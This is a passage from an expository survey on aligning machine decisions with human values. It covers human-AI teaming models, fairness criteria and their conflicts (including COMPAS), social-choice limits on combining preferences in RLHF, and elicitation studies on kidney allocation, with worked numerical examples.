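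This required the human to have a correct picture of the robot's belief, but that alone was not enough. Li and colleagues varied κ, which measures how consistently the human chooses the better action in the logistic model. When κ was 0.5, she acted too randomly for the robot to learn anything stable. When κ was 10, her picture of the robot's belief became accurate after about 80 rounds, compared with 140 when κ was 5, yet the robot learned her preferences better when κ was 5. Their explanation is that a highly consistent person produces fewer actions that distinguish one set of preferences from another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a related effect when they varied how much error the robot expected from the human. The robot did best when it assumed a moderate amount, because many different preferences lead to the same perfect behaviour.

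Neither study of mistaken beliefs involved real people, so we don't yet know how well people track a machine's beliefs. Researchers remain interested in the interactive approach. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) argue that most alignment methods still imitate human behaviour from a fixed record of preferences, and that researchers should design for the interaction instead.

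### A curator that ranks the options differently

The CIRL robot is useful because it shares the human's reward. But Song and colleagues seem to show that a machine with different preferences can be more useful. Their curator ranks all the options and shows the human its top k, and she picks the one that looks best to her. She makes random mistakes, and the curator may too. In their example, Alice chooses a route from a map application. Her true ranking of the routes is x1, x2, x3, and the application's is x1, x3, x2. Its menu of two therefore leaves out x2, the route she sometimes mistakes for x1.

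The example is a favourable one, since Alice never confuses x3 with x1 and gets nothing from x2. Suppose instead that she takes x2 for the best route 10% of the time and x3 5% of the time, so that alone she finds x1 in 85% of cases. Let x1 be worth 10 to her, x3 nothing, and x2 some amount v. (These figures are invented.) Her expected utility from each menu is:

aligned menu, x1 and x2: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × v = 9 + 0.1v

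misaligned menu, x1 and x3: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5

The misaligned menu is better only if v is below 5. When x2 is nearly as good as x1, she loses little by confusing them, and she is better off with a menu where even a mistaken choice gives her a good outcome.

Song and colleagues prove that this pattern holds more widely. A person gains if the curator swaps two options that she values least, but loses if it moves her favourite down. For someone who cares only about getting her favourite, the ideal curator ranks it first and the others in reverse order of her preference, so that the menu contains rivals she will easily reject. The worst curator ranks her favourite last and the others in her order of preference.

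For options in between, the result depends on how people err. Song and colleagues mainly use the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes exponentially less likely with each pair it puts in the wrong order. In this model, a swap helps if some other option is worth far more than the two swapped ones, the person is fairly accurate, and the swapped options are far apart in her ranking. It hurts if both swapped options are close to her favourite in value. It also tends to hurt if she is very inaccurate, because someone who picks almost at random needs the whole menu to be good. We can't always tell which of two curators is better without knowing how accurate everyone is.

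These results assume that a person's errors are random and that the order of the options on the menu doesn't affect their choice. A medic who consistently overrates the loudest casualty would violate the first assumption. Song and colleagues concede that the second is almost certainly false, since people favour options near the top of a list.

Even where the assumptions hold, the results don't show that misalignment is good in general. The curator that helps Alice ranks the same route first as she does and differs from her only on the others, so its designer has to know which route is best. "Aligned" also has a narrower meaning here than in CIRL. Song and colleagues' aligned curator is a weak teammate in this example because it copies Alice's ranking and shows the top of it, without accounting for the mistakes she makes when choosing. A CIRL robot would share her reward, which comes from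 the route she ends up taking. Given her error rates, it would compare the two expected utilities above and show x1 and x3 whenever v was below 5. That menu would look misaligned even though the robot's objective was the same as hers.

Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) show in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that delegating to a machine can be the best choice even when its objective is significantly misaligned with the person's, if the machine is more accurate or can reach options that the person can't. For example, a medic might reasonably delegate to software that gives slightly too little weight to saving limbs but predicts survival much better than she can. She would have to make that judgment separately for each kind of decision.

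### Gains for every user or a larger total

One application usually serves many people, and a menu that suits Alice may not suit Bob. Song and colleagues compare two aims for the designer. Total welfare is the sum of each user type's expected utility, weighted by how common the type is. Uplift means that every type does better with the machine than alone.

Suppose that 99% of users are like Alice and now get nothing from x2, while the other 1% are like Bob, who values only x2. Both types make errors at the rates above, and each values its favourite at 10.

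| Menu | Alice's type | Bob's type | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curator | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| x1 and x2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| x1 and x3 | 9.5 | 0 | about 9.4 |

The menu of x1 and x3 gives the highest total welfare but leaves Bob with nothing. The menu of x1 and x2 achieves uplift because it contains both favourites and still removes one source of error, though its total welfare is about 0.4 lower. Song and colleagues prove that, for people who value only their favourite, showing every option that is somebody's favourite reliably achieves uplift, provided that this leaves at least one option out.

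Often the menu is too short for that, and randomness can then help. Suppose it has room for only one of two groups' favourites, and people searching alone find theirs one time in five. Any fixed menu leaves out at least one group's favourite. A curator that alternates between the two shows each group its favourite half the time, so both do better than they would searching alone, provided they recognise their favourite when they see it. Randomness never raises the maximum total, because a mixture of menus yields an average of their totals, which can't exceed the total from the best menu.

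Song and colleagues used simulations to estimate how much total welfare is lost by requiring uplift. In one set, the largest drop in the best achievable total welfare was from 0.989 to 0.954. They also simulated diners choosing from menus of three out of five kinds of sushi, using about 5,000 people's rankings. The menu with the highest total welfare left many more people worse off than the menu designed for uplift. As the simulated diners became better at recognising what they liked, any fixed menu helped fewer of them. The rankings were real, but Song and colleagues added the errors and derived the utilities from the rank order.

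Uplift is a demanding standard, but it covers only a machine's users, not the other people their decisions affect. A triage curator that helps every type of medic act on her preferences also helps the medic who favours her own unit, which could be bad for the soldiers she puts last.

### Accuracy, reliance and agreement

In the curator model, the best option is whatever the user prefers. Many decisions have a right answer instead, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and the obvious partner for those is the most accurate machine available. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, show that this can be a mistake. In their model, a recommender gives an answer and its confidence, and the person either accepts the answer or solves the case herself. A correct decision earns 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving costs her an extra λ in effort.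 If she solves cases correctly with probability a, she should accept whenever the machine's confidence is at least

a − λ/(1 + β)

For example, a person who is always right, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, has a threshold of 0.75 for accepting a machine's answer and earns 0.5 when she solves a case herself. She could work with either of two machines whose stated confidence is accurate. The first has 74% confidence in every answer, so she never accepts and the team earns 0.5 per case. The second has 95% confidence in half the cases and 50% in the rest, so it is right only 72.5% of the time. She accepts the 95% answers, earning 0.9 on average, and solves the other cases herself for 0.5, so the team earns 0.7 per case. The team does better with the less accurate machine because accuracy has no value in cases where she ignores the advice.

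Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected utility directly. On a data set they built to illustrate the point, this lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the team's expected utility from 0.52 to over 0.6. On real credit data, the most accurate linear classifier was right 73% of the time, but the team's expected utility was 0.487, less than the 0.5 the person would have achieved alone. Training for the team produced a classifier whose confidence was always low, so the person solved everything herself, in effect working without a machine.

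The evidence from real data is weaker than the theoretical argument. Expected utility is calculated as if the machine's stated confidence were accurate. When Bansal and colleagues scored the linear classifiers trained for the team on actual outcomes, the team did worse than with the most accurate classifier on five of the six data sets. Training for the team was also difficult because the team's utility doesn't change with the machine's answers in cases that the person solves herself, so training stalled unless it started from the most accurate classifier.

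*Misaligned by Design*, an economics working paper, gives a more general reason to be cautious about building a person's objective into training. A classifier must both learn to tell cases apart and choose how to label them. Weighting its errors by the person's objective gives it the right incentive for choosing labels but can weaken its incentive to learn. In both of the paper's applications, engineers would get better results by ignoring that objective during training and adjusting the predictions to fit it afterwards.

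Bansal and colleagues' user trusts the machine's confidence completely. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, replace her with someone who trusts a machine that agrees with her. When she feels confident, she follows her own judgment. When she is unsure, she follows the machine with probability r, which equals the share of her confident cases in which it agrees with her. Her accuracy in the unsure cases is then

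r × (machine's accuracy) + (1 − r) × (her own accuracy)

Suppose she is right in 60% of these cases. A machine that is right in 90% of them but contradicts half of her confident judgments raises her accuracy to 75%. One that is right in 80% but contradicts a tenth of them raises it to 78%. Amin and colleagues prove that no single model can achieve both the best possible agreement and the best possible help when the two conflict. They therefore train one model to imitate the person where she is confident and another to specialise in cases where she is unsure, and switch between them. Their tests used real people's accuracy and confidence in judging images, but simulated how people respond to advice. The pair raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard model and up to 6% over a single model trained for the team.

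The imitating model agrees with her even when she is confidently wrong. In the theory this does no harm, because she ignores advice in those cases anyway. But a real person may take the agreement as independent confirmation. For example, a medic who is confident that her own unit should go first would get a machine that agrees with her.

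## Theory: fairness criteria, and combining the preferences of several people

Uplift and complementarity describe what a machine does for the people who use it. Assessing how its decisions treat everyone else requires a fairness criterion, and the common criteria often conflict. Researchers developed most of them for courts and banks, so the first example here is a judge rather than the medic. The judge decides which defendants to detain before trial, and a machine flags those with a high estimated risk of reoffending.

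### Four fairness criteria

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the machine to flag the same share of each group. It suits hiring and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but it is hard to justify for predicting reoffending, as Chouldechova notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017).

Equal error rates means that the machine has the same false-positive rate and the same true-positive rate for every group. The false-positive rate is the share of defendants who would not reoffend that it wrongly flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of those who would reoffend that it correctly flags.

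Equal predictive value requires that, among the defendants the machine flags, the same share go on to reoffend in each group. A flag then implies the same chance of reoffending whichever group the defendant belongs to.

Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people, regardless of group. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) points out that the hard part is choosing a measure of similarity. For example, a medic who favours wounded soldiers from her own unit violates individual fairness if similarity depends only on how much treatment would help each soldier, but not if it also depends on unit membership.

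### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants each. If released, 50 people in group 1 and 20 in group 2 would reoffend, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. The machine flags 80% of the people who would reoffend in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group would reoffend.

In group 1 it therefore flags 40 reoffenders. They make up 80% of the group's flags, so there are 50 flags, 10 of them wrongly given to people among the 50 who would not have reoffended. In group 2 it flags 20 people, of whom 16 are reoffenders and 4 are among the 80 who would not have reoffended.

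| Measure | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

Someone in group 1 who would have stayed out of trouble is four times as likely to get a flag as someone like her in group 2. A cleverer machine with the same two 80% figures could not avoid this, because the other numbers fix the false-positive rate:

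false-positive rate = base rate/(1 − base rate) × (1 − predictive value)/predictive value × true-positive rate

The judge could insist on equal false-positive rates, but then she would have to accept a difference in either predictive value or the share of reoffenders flagged. Raising group 2's rate to 20% would produce 16 wrong flags alongside the 16 correct ones, so a flag would be right 80% of the time in group 1 and 50% in group 2. Cutting group 1's rate to 5% while keeping its predictive value at 80% would mean flagging only 20% of that group's reoffenders.

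Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for machines that give each defendant a probability instead of a flag. They require calibration: among defendants with a score of 30%, for instance, 30% must reoffend in each group. They also require that future reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, y, and that everyone else does too, x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so

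p·y + (1 − p)·x = p

For a base rate of 50% this gives x = 1 − y, and for 20% it gives x = (1 − y)/4. Both equations can hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means perfect prediction. Without perfect prediction, all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates. The result also applies to human judges, since it doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores. Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much, because a method that nearly satisfies all three still needs nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

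The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica studied its scores in Broward County, Florida, and found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that the label had equal predictive value for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of the data supports both claims. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so an imperfect tool with equal predictive value had to have unequal error rates.

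How much this matters depends on what the flag does. Suppose it adds 12 months to a sentence. In the invented example, people who would not have reoffended then serve an average of 2.4 extra months in group 1 and 0.6 in group 2. Chouldechova proves that the difference between these averages is always the added penalty multiplied by the gap in false-positive rates. But some courts use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, and then a false positive may benefit the person flagged.

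A machine can also pass a fairness test and still discriminate. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) imagine a judge who wants to release every white defendant. In both racial groups, 20% of defendants reoffend. The judge detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. He uses black defendants' records to give them scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all 20%. His scores are calibrated and his threshold is the same for everyone, yet he detains some black defendants and no white ones.

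The data also contain errors, because courts observe arrests and convictions rather than crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, note that black and white people who commit the same minor offence often face different chances of arrest. Part of the gap between 51% and 39% may reflect policing, and no test that treats the recorded outcomes as the truth would detect this.

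### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel think equal error rates are usually the wrong goal. They would have a judge choose one acceptable level of risk and detain everyone above it. This is individual fairness, with similarity measured by estimated risk.

Error rates can then differ even when base rates are equal. Suppose everyone in one group of 100 has a 30% risk of reoffending, while in another group of 100, half have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk. The base rate is 30% in both. With a threshold of 40%, the judge detains nobody from the first group and 50 people from the second, 25 of whom would not have reoffended. The false-positive rates are zero and 36%, although she held everyone to the same standard. To make them equal, she would have to detain people with a 30% risk or release people with a 50% risk.

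A single threshold is only as fair as the risk estimates it is applied to, and accurate estimates may have to take group membership into account. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores gender overstates women's risk. Wisconsin began using gender-specific tools for this reason.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated what it would cost to impose parity instead. Their utility function counts the violent crimes that detention prevents and subtracts a fixed cost, c, for each person detained. Detaining someone with risk r adds r − c, so the optimal rule detains everyone whose risk is above c. Under demographic parity or equal false-positive rates, the optimal rule needs a different threshold for each group. They applied these rules to 3,377 defendants from Broward County, with every rule detaining 30% of them:

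| Rule | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Estimated change in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | none | baseline |
| Demographic parity | 17% | +9% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 14% | +7% |
| Demographic parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | +4% |

Without a constraint, the single threshold detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who committed no further violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

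The percentages are based on arrests for violence within two years, so they share the weaknesses of arrest data. Because the utility function gives parity no value, a parity constraint could only lower the score. The table shows how much parity reduces public safety, but someone who also cares about racial disparities could think that reduction is justified.

### A constraint or a term in the utility function

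A designer can build that concern into a machine as a constraint or as a term in its utility function. With a constraint, the machine maximises utility among only those options that satisfy the fairness criterion. If fairness is a term in the utility function, the machine weighs it against the other objectives.

Suppose the medic's machine has six evacuation flights, each with room for one casualty, to divide between two units. In unit 1, the six casualties who would benefit most would gain 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in their chances of survival. In unit 2, the top three would gain 0.65, 0.45 and 0.25. (The figures are invented.) The last column below subtracts 0.1 lives for each extra flight one unit gets over the other.

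| Flights for units 1 and 2 | Expected lives saved | Difference in flights | Utility with the fairness term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 4.15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 4 and 2 | 4.10 | 2 | 3.90 |
| 3 and 3 | 3.75 | 0 | 3.75 |

If only lives count, the machine splits the six flights into five and one. Requiring equal numbers saves 0.4 fewer lives. With the fairness term, the machine chooses four and two, which halves the difference and saves only 0.05 fewer lives than five and one.

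The main argument for including fairness as a term in the objective, instead of as a strict constraint, is that a strict constraint can force a large sacrifice in total benefit for the last bit of equality. *Learning to be Fair* (2021) makes this argument from the policymaker's point of view. Someone who values both the total benefit and an even distribution will usually prefer a compromise between maximizing the total and equalizing the distribution, which strict parity rules out.

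In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) study fairness criteria that depend on what would have happened if, for example, an applicant had been of another race or a college had admitted someone it rejected. In their example, the college's utility from admitting an applicant is the chance that she graduates, plus a bonus if she belongs to an under-represented group. They prove that adding one of these criteria as a constraint almost always produces a policy with fewer graduates and less diversity than the college could have had without it. Under one prominent criterion, the college would have to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

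*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) shows that fairness constraints can also leave both groups worse off, including the people they are meant to help. Its method first finds the policies where neither group's welfare can be improved without reducing the other's, then picks the fairest of those.

The case for a constraint is that a weight protects affected people only as much as the person who set it cares about them. If the medic sets the weight on equal flights and she favours unit 1, she may set it to zero. A constraint set from outside the team applies whatever she prefers, and outsiders can check it by counting flights, without knowing her utility function.

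A constraint also holds when the facts change. Suppose that after the first casualty, everyone in unit 2 would gain only 0.05 from a flight. The machine with the fairness term would go back to giving unit 1 five flights and unit 2 one. A rule that the units may differ by at most two flights would still give unit 2 its second flight, which saves 0.45 fewer lives. People who think each unit has a claim to a share of the flights will see this as the purpose of the rule, while people who care about fairness for its effects will see it as a waste.

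The law gives some support to constraints. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) notes that people often justify parity requirements by the American doctrine of disparate impact, which concerns policies that harm a protected group. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job. The Court did not ask whether the company had meant to discriminate. But the doctrine forbids only unjustified disparities, so it does not require strict parity.

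In a single decision, the two methods can give the same result. For example, a limit of two on the difference in flights leads to the same split as the penalty of 0.1. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) extends earlier proofs about optimal rules, which covered only full parity, to every degree of fairness from none to complete, but somebody still has to choose the degree. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) plots a bank's utility against a fairness score, so that people can see where a small gain in one means a large loss in the other, but it offers no principled way to choose a point on the plot.

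### Power means: extra weight for the worst-off

A penalty on the difference between units works only if someone has named the groups that matter. Power-mean welfare needs only the utility of each person:

M(p) = ((u1^p + ... + un^p)/n)^(1/p)

The exponent p in the power mean controls how much extra weight goes to people who do badly. When p = 1, the power mean is the arithmetic mean of people's utilities. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the utility of the worst-off person as p falls towards minus infinity.

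Suppose one treatment plan gives two soldiers survival chances of 0.9 and 0.3, and another gives each of them 0.55.

| Exponent | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.55, 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1, arithmetic mean | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| p → 0, geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| p → −∞, minimum | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The first plan has the higher arithmetic mean, and the second has the higher geometric mean. The two plans score equally when p is about 0.38. Among the menus that Song and colleagues study, the one with the highest total welfare leaves Bob with nothing. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so maximizing that mean would rule this menu out.

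Each such pair has a tipping point, so a machine can find a person's exponent with the same halving method it uses for weights. *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation* (Becquey, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with losses instead of gains, so its exponents start at 1, and a higher exponent gives more weight to the person who loses most. Written as losses, the two plans are (0.1, 0.7) and (0.45, 0.45), and the tipping point is about 1.43. Someone who picks the equal plan has an exponent above that, and the next question splits the remaining range.

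The exponent can range from 1 to infinity, so the range has no natural middle. Exponents of 1 and 2 often lead to different choices, but exponents of 50 and 60 rarely do. Becquey and colleagues therefore halve the possible difference between two welfare functions instead of the difference between their exponents. Their method needed about ten questions on average and never more than 25.

Becquey and colleagues tested the search on four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, not on people. In a disaster-relief scenario, all four appeared close to utilitarian when the search started at an exponent of 1, but more egalitarian when it started at infinity. The researchers suspect that the models' answers followed whatever position the first questions seemed to imply. The search assumes that a fixed exponent exists, and it returns a precise number even when there isn't one.

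### When team members disagree

A person's weights and exponent may be stable, but her colleagues will have different ones. Recall the triage plans A (0.8 on lives, 0.3 on equity) and B (0.5 and 0.7), where A is better for anyone whose weight on lives, w, is above 4/7. Three medics have to choose together:

| Medic | w | u(A) | u(B) | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.58 | A |
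| Second | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.58 | A |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.64 | B |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | B |

Two medics prefer A by 0.02 each, and the third prefers B by 0.19. A majority vote therefore picks A, but a machine that averages the weights gets w = 0.5 and picks B.

Voting gives each medic equal influence and only requires them to choose an option. With two options, nobody gains by misreporting her preference. But a difference of 0.02 counts as much as one of 0.19, so a nearly indifferent majority can overrule a minority with a strong preference.

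Averaging takes the strength of preferences into account, which gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the first medic claims a weight of 0.9, the average rises to 0.6 and A wins. The median weight is harder to manipulate. It is 0.6 here, and would still be 0.6 if she claimed 0.9. Averaging can also produce a compromise that nobody holds, such as the weight of 0.5 here.

Welfare maximisation picks the plan with the highest total utility, or the highest power mean. If utility is linear, the total always favours the same plan as the averaged weights, so here it picks B. A lower exponent gives more weight to the medic with the lowest utility, which also favours B, because the lowest utility is 0.58 under B and 0.45 under A. But adding up utilities assumes that a utility gain of 0.1 means the same for each medic, and observing their choices cannot confirm this.

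Some decisions don't require a compromise. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) sorts people into clusters with similar weights and learns a separate policy for each cluster. That would suit three medics who each have their own assistant, but not three who must agree on one evacuation plan.

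### What Arrow's theorem rules out

With more than two options, voting has a deeper problem. Suppose speed becomes a third objective, and each medic cares about only one of the three:

| Plan | Lives | Equity | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| G | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The medic who cares about lives ranks the plans E, G, F. The one who cares about equity ranks them F, E, G, and the one who cares about speed ranks them G, F, E. F beats E by two votes to one, E beats G, and G beats F, so whichever plan the team picks, a majority would rather have another. This can't happen if the medics weigh only lives and equity, because they then differ in a single weight and the medic with the middle weight is always on the winning side.

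Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule fully escapes such problems. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule must turn any combination of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. Then it can't satisfy all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
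- No single person's ranking always decides.

Majority voting fails because its ranking can be circular. The Borda count, which gives a plan one point for each rival that each voter ranks below it, always produces a consistent ranking but violates the second condition. With only A and B to choose from, A wins by 2 to 1 among the first three medics. If two slightly worse copies of B are added, the two medics who prefer A rank it above all three rivals and the third ranks it last, so A gets 6 points. B gets 2, 2 and 3, a total of 7, and wins.

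Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. Averaging and welfare maximisation also use the strength of preferences, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but they need people to report those strengths honestly and on scales that can be compared between people.

### Learning one reward from many people

Developers of language models face this problem on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, and an algorithm fits one reward function to all the comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with a high reward. Fitting the reward function combines these people's preferences, even if the developers don't think of it as voting.

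In the simplest case, the result is the Borda count. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes this as already known and cites work that reweights the comparisons to remove the sensitivity to near-copies.

A more restricted reward function can do worse. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test methods for learning linear reward functions against two conditions. Pareto optimality, Arrow's first condition, requires the group ranking to preserve any preference that everyone shares. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to output the majority's ranking whenever the majority's pairwise preferences form a consistent ranking and some set of weights can produce it. They prove that the Bradley–Terry method and a broad family of similar methods fail both conditions.

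The counterexample includes two nearly identical answers that everyone ranks in the same order. The voters disagree about the other answers, and the weights that best fit those larger disagreements put the near-identical pair in the wrong order. The penalty for this mistake is tiny because the two rewards are so close. The Bradley–Terry method would respect unanimous preferences if each answer could have any reward, so the failure comes from requiring rewards to be linear. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports that later work confirmed this.

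Ge and colleagues also construct a rule that satisfies both conditions. It scores each answer by how many others it beats in majority votes. It gives first place to the highest-scoring answer that some set of weights could rank first, and fills the remaining places in the same way, never ranking an answer above one that everyone prefers to it. The rule requires only the majority and unanimous preferences, which developers could estimate from samples or predict from a model of each voter. A food-donation service has used voting among such models. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and don't claim that the rule would produce a better language model.

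Majority consistency is also a questionable goal if preferences differ in strength. For the three medics, it requires choosing A, which has an average utility of 0.55, even though B has 0.60. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss as a method's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect. In the medics' case, the ratio for choosing A is about 1.09.

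In their model, each person chooses according to the logistic formula with consistency κ, so the error rate again indicates how strong preferences are. Suppose two-thirds of a large population share the first medic's weights and one-third share the third medic's. If κ = 10, the first group picks A 55% of the time, since they are almost indifferent, and the second group picks it 13% of the time. A wins only 41% of all comparisons, so the algorithm correctly gives B the higher reward. If κ = 100, the two groups pick A 88% and almost 0% of the time, so A wins 59% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. As κ grows, the result approaches a majority vote.

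Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about κ/2 in some cases. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves this minimum. For κ = 10, its average utility in the worst case is about a fifth of the best achievable. The method chooses a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. With plans E, F and G, it would choose each one a third of the time. RLHF's distortion is at least about κ, and it can grow exponentially with κ when training must also keep the model close to its original behaviour, as is usually the case.

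These are worst cases, and they don't show how much utility real systems lose.

### Fair to the team, unfair to the patients

All of these rules combine only the preferences people give them, so treating those people equally does not prevent bias between patients. In the earlier example, two soldiers have identical wounds and one belongs to the medic's own unit. Suppose all three medics belong to that unit and favour it, with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Their comrade then scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, while the other soldier scores 0.5 with each medic. Majority voting, the Borda count, averaged weights and every power mean of the medics' utilities put the comrade first, so the other soldier waits because of his unit. Pareto optimality even requires this order, because the medics are unanimous.

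One response is to ask the people affected as well. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) elicits values from both decision makers and decision subjects, and keeps the decision makers' utility separate from a score for fairness to the subjects. Giving the soldiers a vote would not be enough, because if nine of twelve casualties belonged to the medics' unit and each voted for his own unit, the majority would again favour the medics' unit.

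A welfare function over the soldiers' own prospects would lead to a different decision. Treating the comrade first gives the two soldiers gains of 0.5 and 0, whose geometric mean is 0. Tossing a coin gives each an expected gain of 0.25, so the geometric mean is 0.25 and the machine should toss the coin. But all three medics prefer treating their comrade first to tossing a coin, so no rule that respects their unanimous preferences could choose the coin toss.

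## Elicitation studies: how people want scarce organs and hospital care allocated

The weights so far have been made-up examples, but researchers have obtained real ones by asking people how to allocate organs and hospital beds, where almost any rule helps some patients at the expense of others. What they learn depends on whether they ask people to compare two patients or the results of whole systems.

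### Choosing between two patients

Many people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who would give them one but isn't a medical match. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors when each donor matches the other pair's patient. Swaps can also involve three or more pairs, which makes too many combinations to check by hand, so exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and elsewhere use algorithms to find swaps. Committees set weights that give some patients priority, often with little explanation.

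Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to base these weights on people's moral judgments. They first asked 100 online workers to name four patient attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was the most popular, with 80 responses in favour and 10 against, although the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, came second (53 to 5), and general health third (44 to 9). Most respondents did not find race an acceptable consideration.

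The researchers turned the top three attributes into eight fictional patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people then chose which patient in each of the 28 possible pairs should get a kidney. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank was chosen in 94% of comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in 6%. Among patients of the same age, respondents preferred a light drinker with a history of cancer to a heavy drinker without one.

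Freedman and colleagues fitted the Bradley–Terry model to these answers. The model gives each patient a score p, which is exp(κ·u) in the earlier notation, and people choose patient i over patient j with probability pi / (pi + pj). The highest score was 1, the next was 0.236 and the lowest was 0.003. These scores describe how often people prefer one patient to another. Scores of 1 and 0.236 mean that about four in five respondents would choose the first patient over the second, but not that saving her is four times as important.

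For this reason the algorithm uses the scores only to break ties. Suppose two patients with blood type B each have a type A donor, and only one type A patient has a type B donor. Only one of the type B patients can swap, and either choice leads to two transplants. The standard algorithm could pick either patient, while the adapted one picks the patient with the higher score. It would never give up a transplant to help a higher-scoring patient, because nobody had asked respondents whether, for example, two young patients should count for more than three old ones.

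In simulations of five years of matching, both algorithms found a match for about 62% of pairs. The standard algorithm matched all eight types of patient at about the same rate, while the adapted one matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring. Almost all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Replacing the scores with weights in the same order that ran only from 1 down to 0.993 led to nearly the same matches.

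Respondents decided who should get a single kidney, and Freedman and colleagues turned their answers into a rule that gave older heavy drinkers about half the chance of a match that healthy young people had. Nobody asked respondents whether they wanted this result, or whether the burden should fall mainly on patients who were already hard to match. The researchers present the work as a proof of concept and advise against using these weights in a real exchange, which would need input from patients, donors and medical staff.

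### Preferences over decisions and over outcomes

People can have preferences over decisions in particular cases, such as which patient should get a kidney, or over the system's long-run outcomes, such as more years of life or fewer deaths on the waiting list. Zilberstein and colleagues credit this distinction to Dickerson and Sandholm's 2015 work on kidney exchange, and argue that asking about decisions confuses means with ends.

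People may choose a 30-year-old patient over a 70-year-old for different reasons, and the choice alone doesn't show which reason someone has. She may expect the younger patient to gain more years of life. In that case age is only a rough guide to what she cares about, and a machine that could predict the gain directly should sometimes choose the older patient. Or she may believe that everyone deserves a chance to grow old, in which case age itself matters. She would also find it hard to foresee the effects of applying her choice as a general rule, because each organ given to one patient changes who is still waiting when the next one arrives. An optimiser can work out those effects if she tells it what she wants the system to achieve.

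Some preferences, however, are about the decisions themselves and not only their outcomes. The respondents who held heavy drinking against a patient may have thought that people who damage their own health have a weaker claim to a kidney. A total of life years can't represent that view, or the view that race should never count, whatever the effect on the total. If people state only the outcomes they want, the optimiser can use any patient attribute that helps achieve them. Designers who want to respect people's limits on how those outcomes are achieved have to ask about those limits separately, as Freedman and colleagues did in their first survey.

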